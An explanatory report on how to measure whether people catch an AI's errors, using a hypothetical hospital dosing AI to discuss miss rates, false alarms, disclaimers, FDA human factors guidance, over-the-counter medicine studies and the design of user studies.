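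A score still could not replace that measurement. Most of these correlations link trust to following the AI, whether or not the AI was right, but the safety claim concerns only cases where it is wrong. No point on a scale from 1 to 7 corresponds to a 2% miss rate, so the hospital cannot derive a required score from the hazard. Questionnaires about behaviour have a similar weakness. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes one that sorts people's use of generative AI into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative, but it depends on people reporting their own habits accurately.

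People also rely on systems they do not trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about AI's mathematics but used it anyway, because "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The on-call doctor who approves doses from home at night may be in a similar position.

### Trust matched to reliability

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) is the standard account of how trust differs from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it, because time pressure, effort and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on the agent.

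Their aim is trust that fits what the automation can do, and they describe the fit in three ways:

- Calibration is how closely trust matches the automation's capability. A well-calibrated pharmacist knows that the AI is dangerously wrong about once in 200 doses.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a new version made ten times as many errors and the pharmacist trusted it only slightly less, resolution would be poor.
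- Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions or moments. A pharmacist might trust the AI with most drugs but not with those that the kidneys clear, or trust it less on a day when laboratory results are arriving late.

For catching errors, specificity is the most useful of the three, because with it the pharmacist knows where to look. Calibration alone helps very little. A pharmacist who knew that the AI got one dose in 200 wrong, and rejected one in 200 at random, would reject doses at the right rate but miss 99.5% of the dangerous ones.

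### Two users who accept equally often

Imagine an AI that is right 95% of the time, and two people who each accept 95% of its outputs. Both seem to rely on it exactly as much as it deserves. Over 2,000 outputs, they behave like this:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 1,900 | 1,805 (95%) | 1,862 (98%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 100 | 95 (95%) | 38 (38%) |
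| All outputs accepted, out of 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,900 (95%) |

Two users can accept an AI's outputs at the same overall rate even if one can usually tell right outputs from wrong ones and the other cannot, and so accepts both equally often. The difference in safety shows only when acceptance of wrong outputs is measured separately. Experiments have found people who behave somewhat like the second user. Patton describes "probability matching", in which people agree with an automated aid about as often as it is right.

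The share of correct decisions is a better measure than overall acceptance, but a user can score well on it without catching any errors. User A decides correctly 90.5% of the time and User B 96.2%. Someone who accepted everything would score 95%, more than User A. With the dosing AI, a pharmacist who approved every dose would score 99.5%.

Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed reported the accuracy of final decisions, and 13 reported how often people accepted wrong advice. They selected only studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance, so studies in the wider literature probably report how often people accepted wrong advice less frequently. Anyone citing an experiment to support a safety claim needs to check that it includes this figure.

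Nine of the studies used a newer measure, which counts only the cases in which the person was right before the AI gave wrong advice. This isolates the AI's influence, which is useful for research. But it leaves out cases in which the pharmacist would have chosen the same wrong dose without the AI, even though the patient is no safer in those cases. The hospital needs the plain miss rate, which includes every wrong dose that gets approved.

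User B is much better than User A but still misses far too many errors for the pharmacy. A miss rate of 38% would let through 19 of the 50 dangerous errors in every 10,000 doses, and the hospital's limit is one. A pharmacist could meet that limit by rejecting every dose, so the safety case also needs a claim about how often staff reject correct doses. At User B's rate, they would reject 2% of correct doses, or about four a day when the pharmacy handles 200, and each rejection could delay a patient's treatment.

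### Obeying a warning, obeying a limit and refusing bad advice

"Users will comply" can refer to three behaviours, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Obeying a warning means responding when a message appears, as a pharmacist does by investigating a flagged dose. This is usually the easiest to measure, because the system can record each warning and what the person did next. The claim should be about the share of justified warnings that people act on.

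People obey a limit on use by using the AI only for its intended tasks, and often nothing on the screen shows that they did so. An employer that bans staff from pasting customer records into a chatbot can count the chats that contain records, but not the times someone was tempted and held back. The claim "at most 1 chat in 1,000 contains a customer record" is therefore better than "99% of staff obey the rule", because an auditor can check it by reading a sample of chats.

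Refusing bad advice means rejecting a wrong output, usually without any sign that it is wrong. A claim that people will do this is the reliance claim again, and testing it means measuring the miss rate. People who have doubts don't always refuse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system, and another in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less.

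Researchers add to the confusion by using "compliance" in different ways. Ranes and colleagues recorded compliance when an aviator switched the automation on after a prompt. In studies of decision aids, it can mean agreeing with the aid's recommendation, so a pharmacist who approves a recommended overdose has complied. High compliance may therefore be evidence of safety or of danger, depending on what people complied with.

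### The cost of false alarms

When an alarm often sounds for no reason, people respond to it more slowly or stop responding, according to research Patton reviews. When an alarm misses real problems, people stop treating silence as reassurance and check the system more often themselves. A claim about a warning should therefore give separate rates for what people do when the warning appears and when it does not.

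False alarms can cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive warning. Suppose the hospital's flag goes off for 400 of every 10,000 doses and catches 40 of the 50 dangerous errors. That is eight flags a day, of which fewer than one is justified on average. If each flag takes two extra minutes to investigate, the pharmacist spends 16 extra minutes a day. If staff act on 95% of the justified flags, they stop 38 dangerous doses.

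The hospital now makes the flag more sensitive. It catches 45 of the 50 errors, but goes off for 2,000 doses, or 40 a day. Investigating them all would take 80 minutes, which is all the time the pharmacist had left for the telephone, the counter and lunch. If staff start to skip flags and act on only 80% of the justified ones, they stop 36 dangerous doses, and patients are slightly less safe than they were with the less sensitive flag. These figures are invented, and the hospital would have to measure how far the share of justified flags that staff act on falls, which is from 95% to 80% in this example.

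The same applies to a chatbot that attaches a warning to every answer. If nearly all its answers are right, nearly all those warnings are false alarms.

### What disclaimers and stated uncertainty change

Safety cases for chatbots may well rely on a line telling users that answers could be wrong. Bo and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests of whether such a line changes what people do. They gave 400 participants two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. After answering alone, participants saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, some of it good and some bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that didn't state the answer.

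The three changes reduced overreliance but generally reduced useful reliance too. People became more reluctant to take the AI's advice without becoming much better at telling good advice from bad. Only the disclaimer improved that ability, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one.

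A general increase in caution can still be worthwhile where missing an error is much worse than making an unnecessary check, as in a pharmacy. But each participant answered only four questions, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would still notice the disclaimer after seeing it 200 times a day for a month.

Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is a poor substitute for watching what they do. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short advisory texts and found no significant difference between disclaimers in different positions. People rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for texts that had one, so these ratings can hardly be measuring the disclaimer's effect. In comments from this small survey, some participants took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest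 about its limitations, and one reported more confidence in the information as a result.

A general disclaimer also doesn't help people find the error, because someone who knows that an answer may be wrong still needs the knowledge to work out which part is wrong. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024) describes one patient asking GPT-4 about long-standing neck pain while a doctor looked on. GPT-4's answers repeatedly included a statement that it was not a doctor. The patient still found its suggestion of ibuprofen plausible, but the doctor objected. This is only one case, so it proves little.

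More specific signals of uncertainty have had mixed results. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting its errors. When uncertainty was marked at the level of relations, people clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They appeared to treat the AI's account of its own uncertainty as a replacement for checking. Raees and Papangelis list a study in which showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. Research summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) suggests that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the sources barely support the answer.

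These results do not justify assuming that a label will make people more careful, or even that it will do no harm. A developer who wants to count a label as a safeguard has to test that exact label where users will see it, comparing how often people accept wrong outputs with and without it.

Measures that require some effort from the user have worked better. Raees and Papangelis list several that improved appropriate reliance, including a second opinion and "cognitive forcing" (designs that make people think before they can accept an answer). These measures also take time. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who received guidance instead of an answer relied on their own judgement more successfully but took significantly longer. If a similar design added half a minute to each of the pharmacist's 200 doses, that would total an hour and forty minutes a day, twenty minutes more than the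 shift has left.

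## Usability evidence in medical device and medicine regulation

Medical device regulators have long asked manufacturers for evidence about users as well as devices. In the United States, the main guidance is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates both devices and medicines. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may use a different approach if it satisfies the law.

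The process is a search for use errors, which are actions or failures to act that lead to a result the manufacturer did not intend and the user did not expect. A fault in the device alone does not count. When a pharmacist approves a dangerous dose that the AI proposed, both have failed, so the approval would count as a use error if the manufacturer had expected pharmacists to catch such doses.

### From a list of tasks to the critical ones

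A manufacturer starts by describing who will use the device, where, and with how much training. It then divides use of the device into tasks. In FDA's example, using a blood glucose meter involves seven tasks, from inserting a test strip to interpreting the reading and deciding what to do next. For each task, analysts ask what a user might do wrong, what would make the mistake more likely, and what harm could follow. They also review complaints, recalls and incident reports about similar products.

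This work produces a use-related risk analysis, which is usually a table with one row per task. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, a set of slides from FDA's human factors team, show the recommended columns. For the dosing AI, a shortened version with invented entries might look like this:

| Task | Possible use error | Worst harm | Critical? | Control | Test of the control |
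|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check an unflagged dose of a kidney-cleared drug | Approves it without looking at the kidney results | Fatal overdose | Yes | The results appear beside the dose | A simulated shift that includes a wrong, unflagged dose |
| Interpret a missing flag | Takes it to mean that the dose is safe | Fatal overdose | Yes | Wording on the screen, and training | An open question about what a missing flag means |
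| Export the monthly workload report | Picks the wrong month | None to patients | No | None | None |

Whether a task is critical depends only on how serious the harm could be. Elsewhere in their risk analysis, device makers follow ISO 14971, which defines risk as a combination of severity and probability. For use errors, FDA gives more weight to severity, because the probability is very hard to determine and many errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss a fatal mistake as unlikely. But it also never has to estimate how often the mistake happens, which the hospital needs to know for its 2% limit on the miss rate.

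### Early tests that change the design

While the design is unfinished, the manufacturer runs formative evaluations, tests meant to expose problems early enough to fix them cheaply. These tests can use anything from a simple mock-up to an advanced prototype. In a cognitive walk-through, a facilitator guides someone through using the device and asks what they are thinking. In simulated use, people use the device more independently, perhaps on a manikin instead of a patient.

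The manufacturer's own employees may take part in formative tests, although FDA warns that they may know the device too well or hesitate to criticise it. Participants can also be unrealistically careful or well trained. A formative test that finds few problems is therefore weak evidence that the device has few.

When a test finds a problem, FDA prefers changing the design to adding a protective measure such as an alert, and prefers either to a warning or more training. Users may not have the label with them, and they forget what they learned in training. In one hypothetical FDA example, people setting up a dialysis machine connect the fresh and used fluid to the wrong ports because all the connectors are identical. The manufacturer could make the labels more distinctive, but it would then have to test whether users still mixed up the containers. In the example, it would need no further test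 if it instead used connectors that cannot join the wrong parts.

For the same reason, showing the kidney results beside every dose is better than training pharmacists to open them. The hospital then doesn't have to show in its safety case that pharmacists will open the results as trained, though they still have to read them and draw the right conclusion.

### The validation test

The manufacturer then tests the finished design in human factors validation. Participants must represent the real users, perform every critical task and work in conditions realistic enough for the results to apply outside the test. FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. The on-call doctors work from home on different equipment from the pharmacists, so the two would probably count as separate groups and the dosing AI would need at least 30 participants.

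Several of the rules are there to stop the test from making people perform better than they would at work:

- Employees of the manufacturer may not take part, except in rare cases where they are the only users.
- Participants get the training that real users would get, followed by a gap of an hour or even several days, because people forget.
- They may consult the instructions, but nobody tells them to.
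- They do not think aloud, since people at work do not.

Observers record use errors as well as close calls, in which someone makes a mistake but recovers in time. Watching users does not reveal everything they know, so testers also ask open, neutral questions about warnings and limits. Testers interview users last. Interviews can explain an error but cannot replace observation, because some users make several mistakes without noticing any of them.

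Usability testing is harder with an AI product because the pharmacist's most important task, rejecting an overdose, arises only when the AI is wrong. If a test session used 20 doses picked at random from the hypothetical AI's output, there would be about a 90% chance that none was dangerous. Every pharmacist could then complete the session perfectly without having to reject an overdose. FDA wants tests to include rare tasks when the possible harm justifies it, so the manufacturer would have to deliberately include errors among the test doses.

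### No pass mark

The validation test has no numerical pass mark. The FDA calls it "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise". Testers record use errors to find out which part of the design caused them, and the manufacturer must investigate the root cause of each one.

In a hypothetical example, three participants start to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient, and the observers cannot tell why. In interviews, the three explain that the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no error describe the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the mistake. If 15 people had taken part in the first test, the original screen would have met a pass mark of 80%, because 12 of them would have made no error.

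FDA accepts additional training or a new instruction in the manual as a fix for such a problem only if the manufacturer has data showing that it works. The manufacturer also cannot put off correcting a fixable flaw until the next version. Serious errors may remain only if the manufacturer shows that reducing them further is impossible or impractical, and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

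A device can therefore pass its usability test even though people knowingly ignore an instruction. In another of FDA's examples, users of a glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it". FDA accepts the remaining risk because a better design would be unlikely to change the habit and the meter is worth having. That decision is reasonable, but it would still be false to claim in a safety case that users disinfect their fingers.

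FDA bases its minimum of 15 people on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, which measured how many problems a sample finds, not how often those problems occur. In the experiment, 60 people with varying experience used the same software. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but one found only 55%. Increasing the sample from 15 to 30 added less than two percentage points. FDA acknowledges that subtle problems and highly skilled users call for larger samples, and that some types of device may need more than 15 people per group.

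The main international standard is IEC 62366-1, *Application of usability engineering to medical devices*. FDA recognises it and draws on it for several definitions. The standard calls the final test a summative evaluation. According to a textbook chapter, *What is an appropriate sample size?*, other regulators that recognise the standard do not specify a number of participants, but they implicitly expect manufacturers to meet the prevailing standard of care.

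### What a manufacturer has to submit

Manufacturers were often unsure whether an application had to include the results of usability testing. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) is meant to settle that. The agency issued this second guidance on 29 May 2026 and put it into effect on 1 August. It complements the 2016 guidance and is not binding either. A manufacturer works through up to four questions, which FDA calls decision points:

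- A: Is the product a modification of a device that FDA has already authorised? If so, go to B. If it is new, go to C. A manufacturer reusing evidence from its own earlier device, with the same or a similar interface, can also answer yes.
- B: Does the change affect the user interface, the users, the uses, the setting, the training or the labelling? If not, the application is in Category 1. Otherwise, go to C.
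- C: Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a modification add or affect any? If not, the application is in Category 2. Otherwise, go to D.
- D: Given the interface's history, its complexity and how well the existing safeguards work, should the application include validation results? If not, it is in Category 2. If so, it is in Category 3.

Category 1 needs only a conclusion and a short summary. For Category 2, the manufacturer also describes the users, the interface and any known problems, and explains why it is not submitting validation results. Category 3 calls for a full report, including the use-related risk analysis and the validation test.

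One of the agency's examples is an implanted infusion pump, which a doctor programs with a separate controller. If the manufacturer enlarges the drug reservoir, the labelling changes but the drug's concentration and the dose calculation do not. No critical task is affected, so the application is in Category 2. If the manufacturer replaces the controller's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen and new icons, the application is in Category 3. According to FDA's 2022 draft of the guidance, choosing and confirming a unit of measurement takes extra steps on the new screen, and doctors used to the old one may carry over habits that no longer work.

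The other example is a lancet, a small blade for drawing a drop of blood. It is a new product with critical tasks, but it is simple and closely resembles lancets people have used for many years. The manufacturer can stay in Category 2 by explaining this. Under the draft, which had no decision point D, the lancet's critical tasks would have put it in Category 3.

Decision point D therefore lets past experience replace a new test, which makes sense for a lancet. For a modified device, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes the final guidance as saying that the manufacturer needs "objective evidence that the risk controls remain effective". *Decision Point D and Other Changes*, from humanfactors.ca, lists complex interfaces, novel technology and recent recalls caused by use errors among the reasons to test. A novel AI product could not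 easily claim a long history of safe use.

Whether a company must submit usability test results will sometimes be a matter of opinion. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, Lenz (2026) asks whether a good safety record could exempt a complex interface from testing. Lenz advises companies to have their results ready even if they believe they need not submit them, because reviewers are likely to ask for them.

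### A better algorithm behind the same screen

FDA's example for Category 1 is an AI that helps doctors find abnormal growths in the gut by marking suspicious areas on live endoscopy video. The manufacturer improves the algorithm but does not change the interface, labelling or training. The answer at decision point B is therefore no, so the manufacturer skips the questions about critical tasks.

When the agency classified the first system of this kind, in an order published in the Federal Register (2023), it listed errors caused by "user overreliance on the device" among the risks to health. To control that risk, it required a usability assessment and labelling that warns against overreliance. In the Category 1 example, the warning stays the same and the manufacturer submits no new usability data. Yet a change in accuracy can change how carefully people look. In the letter-search experiment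 by Matzen and colleagues, people who used an AI were worse than people without one at finding targets that the AI had failed to mark.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 growths and doctors act on every mark. The old algorithm marks 900, and doctors find half of the remaining 100 themselves, for a total of 950. The new algorithm marks 920. If doctors still find half of the rest, the total rises to 960. If they have come to depend on the marks and find only a quarter of the rest, the total is 940, which is lower than with the old algorithm. A larger improvement in the algorithm would leave more room for such a decline. If it marked 950 growths, doctors could find none of the others and still match the old total.

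Reliance could also improve if the new algorithm raised fewer false alarms, because doctors might take its marks more seriously. FDA's 2016 guidance describes a hypothetical user who ignores a genuine overheating warning because the device has given repeated false alarms. The warning's accuracy affected how the user responded even though its wording stayed the same.

There is still a good case for the rule, because the category determines only what the manufacturer sends to FDA. According to FDA's transcript of its July 2026 town hall on the guidance, Fiala said that a Category 1 device must meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar Category 3 device. Manufacturers must still validate their designs and keep records, and Lenz expects that inspectors may look more closely at this evidence.

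Another usability test might not reveal the problem anyway. Testing fifteen doctors on a familiar screen could show whether the marks are visible and whether anyone misunderstands them. But such a test is designed to find confusing features, so a drop from finding half of the unmarked growths to finding a quarter would be hard to detect. Repeating the test after every update would also cost money and delay improvements that help patients.

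The regulation also requires clinical performance testing, under expected conditions of use, to show that the device works as intended. If doctors examine patients with the new algorithm and researchers count the growths the doctors find, the result includes any effect of reliance on it. But a manufacturer that tests the algorithm only on recorded videos learns how many growths it marks, not how many a doctor finds while using it. In their 2021 principles for machine learning in medical devices, FDA, Health Canada and the UK medicines regulator likewise emphasised the performance of the human and AI together over that of the model alone.

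The rule is therefore a reasonable way to decide when to ask for another usability report, but it does not justify assuming that people will rely on the new version as they did on the old one. The sample wording on Fiala and Maiorana's slides comes close to that assumption, because it moves from the interface, users and training being the same to the conclusion that "no additional risk-control measures are necessary".

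The questions at decision point B also rank some changes oddly. In the 2022 draft, an application to enlarge the text on an anaesthesia machine's screen from 12 to 14 points falls in Category 2 and requires a fuller explanation than an application to change which growths an AI points out. It would help to add a question about whether the change affects how often the AI is wrong or which errors it makes. If it does, and safety depends on people catching those errors, the manufacturer should measure how people perform with the new version.

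### Medicines sold without a prescription

A company that wants to sell a medicine without a prescription has to show that people can use it safely without a doctor's help. FDA may ask for up to three kinds of study, which correspond closely to separate claims about people:

| Study | What participants do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Label comprehension | Read the label and answer questions, often about imaginary people: "Anna has a stomach ulcer. Can she take this medicine?" | Comprehension |
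| Self-selection | Read the label and decide whether the medicine is suitable for them, given their own health | Decision |
| Actual use | Take the medicine home and use it as they would if they had bought it in a shop | Compliance |

The separation is useful because someone can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. A person may correctly say that Anna should not take the medicine, then choose to take it themselves because they have forgotten an old ulcer or think it no longer counts. Another may choose correctly, then take a double dose because the pain has not gone away.

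Unlike the device usability test, these studies usually have numerical targets. Under FDA guidance on label comprehension (2010) and self-selection (2013), the company sets targets for each medicine in advance, according to how much harm a mistake could do. For comprehension, companies commonly choose 80% to 90%, with the higher figures for the most important warnings. They often require the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to reach the target, so in a study of 400 people with a target of 90%, about 93% would have to answer correctly. Targets in actual-use studies likewise depend on the medicine and the behaviour being studied.

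A 90% target can be strict enough when few people need the warning. Suppose a warning applies to 1 buyer in 100 and 10% of buyers misunderstand it. If those it applies to understand it as well as everyone else, 1 buyer in 1,000 both needs the warning and misunderstands it. But those buyers may understand it less or more well than others, which is one reason to recruit people with the relevant condition for a self-selection study. The same target would not be strict enough for the hospital's missing flag, because three of the 30 people on the rota could misunderstand it.

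Actual-use studies come closest to observing compliance, but their results depend on accurate records. In the trial of Opill, the first daily contraceptive pill approved for sale without a prescription in the United States, about 30% of participants reported taking more tablets than they had received. Some of these reports must have been wrong, which made it harder to tell how well people had followed the instructions. FDA still approved the pill in July 2023, after its advisers had voted unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks. In its 2016 device guidance, FDA says that users' reports alone are inadequate evidence of how people use a device at home. The hospital should likewise take its compliance figures from the software's record of who opened the kidney results, not from a staff survey.

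### The European leaflet test

In the European Union, companies must consult patients about the leaflet that comes with a medicine, usually with a readability test. Testers ask participants to find a piece of information in the leaflet and explain it in their own words. Under the European Commission's 2009 guideline, a leaflet succeeds if 90% of participants can find the information and 90% of those can show that they understand it. That is 81% of all participants, so almost one reader in five may fail to find or understand a given point.

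Reporting the two rates separately shows the company what to fix. If people cannot find the maximum dose, the dose may need a clearer heading. If they find it but misread it, the sentence needs rewording.

The leaflet test is less informative about use at home, where nobody points people to the information and many never open the leaflet.

### Infusion pumps and the assurance case

In guidance finalised in 2014, FDA recommended that manufacturers of one type of device, the infusion pump, submit their evidence as a safety case, which it called an assurance case. Infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body. Between 2005 and 2009, FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them. The causes included software defects, mechanical failures and confusing interfaces.

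A safety case connects a usability test to the hazard it is supposed to address. For example, a nurse programming an infusion pump could type 50 instead of 5.0 and give a patient ten times the intended dose. The manufacturer might claim that the pump prevents this because it rejects doses above a limit for each drug and nurses understand the message it displays. A software test would support the first reason, and a usability validation test would support the second. A reviewer could then ask what happens when a nurse selects the wrong drug, because the limit would be wrong too. That gap would be easier to overlook in a list of completed tests.

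However, an assurance case does not make its evidence stronger. If the validation test was qualitative, an argument built on it cannot support a numerical claim about how often nurses misread the message.

### Generative AI devices

In November 2024, FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence generative AI devices need before approval, how to manage their risks and how to monitor them after release. The committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. Such devices are hard to assess with a process that tests a finished interface, because a chatbot writes much of what its users see, including many of its own warnings, and may word them differently each time. A test with fifteen people could cover a fixed warning, but not every version the chatbot might produce.

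Generative AI also blurs the distinction between algorithm and interface that decision point B depends on. The lesion detector can draw the same box around a growth before and after an update, but a new language model may explain a dose at greater length, sound more confident or leave out a caveat. FDA defines the user interface as every point of interaction between user and device, so it would be hard to argue that changing the language model leaves the interface unchanged. The agency has so far avoided a rigid definition of a complex interface. At the FDA town hall, Maiorana said that features such as AI and adaptive algorithms keep shifting what "complex" means.

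Some medical software does not go through this process. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they are not intended to rely primarily on the software. FDA (2026) reissued its guidance on such software on 29 January, replacing a version issued three weeks earlier. The status of the dosing AI in the US could therefore depend partly on an assumption about reliance. The condition covers what professionals can review and how the maker intends them to use the software, but a pharmacist who can review the reasoning could still approve most doses without reading it.

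### What the hospital could claim after a successful test

Suppose the manufacturer of the dosing AI follows the whole US process. In an early test, several pharmacists take a missing flag to mean that a dose is safe. The manufacturer changes the screen, and in the validation test all 15 pharmacists and all 15 on-call doctors correctly explain what a missing flag means and reject an overdose planted in the test.

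This would be good evidence that the manufacturer had found and fixed a dangerous flaw. It would also support a claim that the task is feasible, since people like the intended users managed it with the real screen and the normal training. Reviewers would have less reason to worry about an unreadable display, a misleading label or missing information. Patients would probably be safer, although nobody would know by how much.

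The hospital still could not claim a miss rate of 2%. Even if pharmacists missed one overdose in ten, a group of 15 who each checked one overdose would catch them all about one time in five. The test also did not measure how well pharmacists catch errors after months of correct doses, when they have 150 more to check before the end of a shift. To support the number in its safety case, the hospital needs a study designed to measure how often pharmacists miss the AI's errors.

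## Designing a user study that can support the claim

An AI can do well on a task by itself but much worse when people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for medical advice. The study recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used what they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

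The researchers also put the scenarios directly to the models, and then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People given a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

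The transcripts show that the exchange broke down partly because people often left out facts that the model needed. Given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition at least 90% of the time, but in conversation they did so only 66% to 73% of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

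The second breakdown came after the model had answered. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were right, so people had hardly managed to pick out the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent, which made this harder. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, though only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

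Models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well their users performed. Models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions for which people using them scored below 20%.

The participants acted out a scenario without the fear or urgency of a real illness, and newer models have since replaced the three in the study. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots. The study's design is still a good template for the hospital, which has to make most of the same choices.

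### The participants and the system version

Bean and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the UK adult population, which suits a chatbot for the general public, but the hospital needs participants who approve doses. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, 2025) tested a group closer to this. In that trial, 30 licensed US pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images, and an AI advised them on half of the bottles. But only six worked in hospitals, and the trial excluded anyone who wore multifocal glasses, which probably ruled out many older pharmacists.

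Participants' age and experience could greatly affect how often they miss the AI's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5% of the time. A hospital that tested senior pharmacists and then put new recruits on the night shift would be using a miss rate measured on the wrong group.

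For a public product, an average can hide poor performance for some groups of users. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people asked an AI agent to handle shopping tasks such as returning an order. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Participants should use the version of the AI that the claim covers, on the screen that staff will have. Lester tested two screens for the same AI. One showed yes-or-no matches for features such as colour and shape, and the other added a chart of the AI's confidence. Pharmacists were faster and better at rejecting bad advice with the chart. The errors shown to participants should also come from that version, because the AI might never make the errors that researchers invent. Lester took errors from a file of the AI's real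 mistakes. A chatbot's wording varies, so a study of one would also have to include many of its answers.

### A comparison group without AI

Without a control group, Bean's study would have shown only that people with a chatbot name a relevant condition about a third of the time. Readers might have assumed that people without a chatbot do even worse.

A comparison group also helps explain the misses. In Lester's trial, pharmacists working alone failed to reject 18.8% of the wrongly filled bottles. With the yes-or-no screen, they failed to reject 23.3% of the wrongly filled bottles that the AI had approved. Pharmacists miss many wrong bottles without the AI, so not all of those misses can be attributed to it. If the hospital found the same pattern, redesigning the AI's screen might help very little, and giving pharmacists more time or clearer records would help more.

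The comparison can also reveal the opposite harm, where wrong AI advice leads pharmacists to reject correctly filled bottles. Pharmacists working alone accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting one, they accepted it 81.2% of the time with the yes-or-no screen and 86.2% with the chart.

Each of Lester's pharmacists checked 100 bottles with the AI and 100 without it, in random order. Comparing people with themselves requires fewer participants than comparing separate groups, but habits from one half can carry over into the other. The 2% limit in the hospital's numerical claim applies to all misses, whatever their cause, so the results without the AI are useful only as background.

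### Seeded errors and the effect of rarity

At the AI's real error rate, a pharmacist meets one dangerous error in 200 doses. If the hospital wants 30 pharmacists to face ten errors each, each must check 2,000 doses, which takes ten working days. If researchers instead make one dose in five wrong, each pharmacist needs to check only 50 doses, which takes an hour and forty minutes at two minutes a dose. Lester made a similar compromise by lowering the trial AI's accuracy from 98.46% to 79%, so that pharmacists would see enough errors in a manageable number of bottles.

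The shorter study will probably make the pharmacists look better than they are, because people miss a larger share of things they rarely encounter. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms.

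*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists three explanations from earlier research. People who rarely find a target may stop searching sooner, require stronger evidence before reporting one, or direct less attention to the features that identify it. A pharmacist might similarly close the kidney results after a glance, explain away an odd figure, or no longer think to look for a particular kind of overdose.

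Demanding stronger evidence can be quite rational. Suppose something about a dose looks odd, and such a sign is 50 times as common among dangerous doses as among safe ones. In a test where 20% of doses are dangerous, the odds before seeing the sign are 1 to 4. The sign multiplies them by 50, to 12.5 to 1, so the dose is about 93% likely to be dangerous. On the ward, where 0.5% are dangerous, the odds start at 1 to 199 and rise only to about 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A pharmacist who intervenes when a dose is more likely wrong than right will catch it in the test and let it through on the ward. (With a possible overdose at stake, 20% is of course more than enough reason to check further.)

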